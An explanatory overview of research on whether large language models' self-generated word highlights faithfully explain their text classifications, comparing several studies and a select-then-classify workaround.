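A large language model can classify a text and then, if asked, generate a list of the words behind its decision. Unlike a classifier that selects words first and sees only those, it has already read the whole text, so there is no guarantee that it used only the words it lists. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that asking a language model to explain itself cannot ensure a faithful explanation.

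The lists can still be faithful. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. They had the models classify film-review sentences, find signs of forced labour in news articles and check claims about climate change. On the English film-review sentences, agreement between the models' highlights and those of human annotators was mostly moderate. Across all tasks, agreement depended strongly on text length and task difficulty.

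Brandl and Eberle also altered the input tokens to test faithfulness, and concluded that the requested highlights were faithful. Two methods that trace the output back through the network, one of them gradient × input, tended to emphasise formatting and structural tokens instead. Those methods may still be faithful, since a model can rely on such tokens. For the film reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle asked the models to highlight words only after a correct answer, so those results provide little evidence about explanations of mistakes. The comparison didn't include LIME or plain attention weights.

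*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found the opposite. Methods that calculate word scores from the model were more faithful than requested highlights and generally agreed better with people, especially after fine-tuning. The paper notes that requested highlights depend on how well a model follows instructions, so larger models might do better, and that its faithfulness tests use altered texts unlike the training data. Neither study therefore settles the question. In a 2023 study of ChatGPT that Brandl and Eberle summarise, no method was clearly the most faithful.

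*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) extends the comparison to longer texts, using transcripts of lessons. It applies matching deletion tests to a language model's ranking of sentences and to SHAP scores from smaller models. The language model's rankings matched model behaviour in only some cases. Liu and colleagues found that their small, specialised networks agreed with human highlights about as well as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and sometimes better.

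Someone who wants the guarantee of a select-then-classify system can ask the model for the important words, then ask it in a new conversation to classify those words alone. The classification then can't depend directly on any other words, but the model may still have chosen the words to fit a label it had already predicted. For the running sentence, it could return only "dull" after classifying the review as negative because of "plot".
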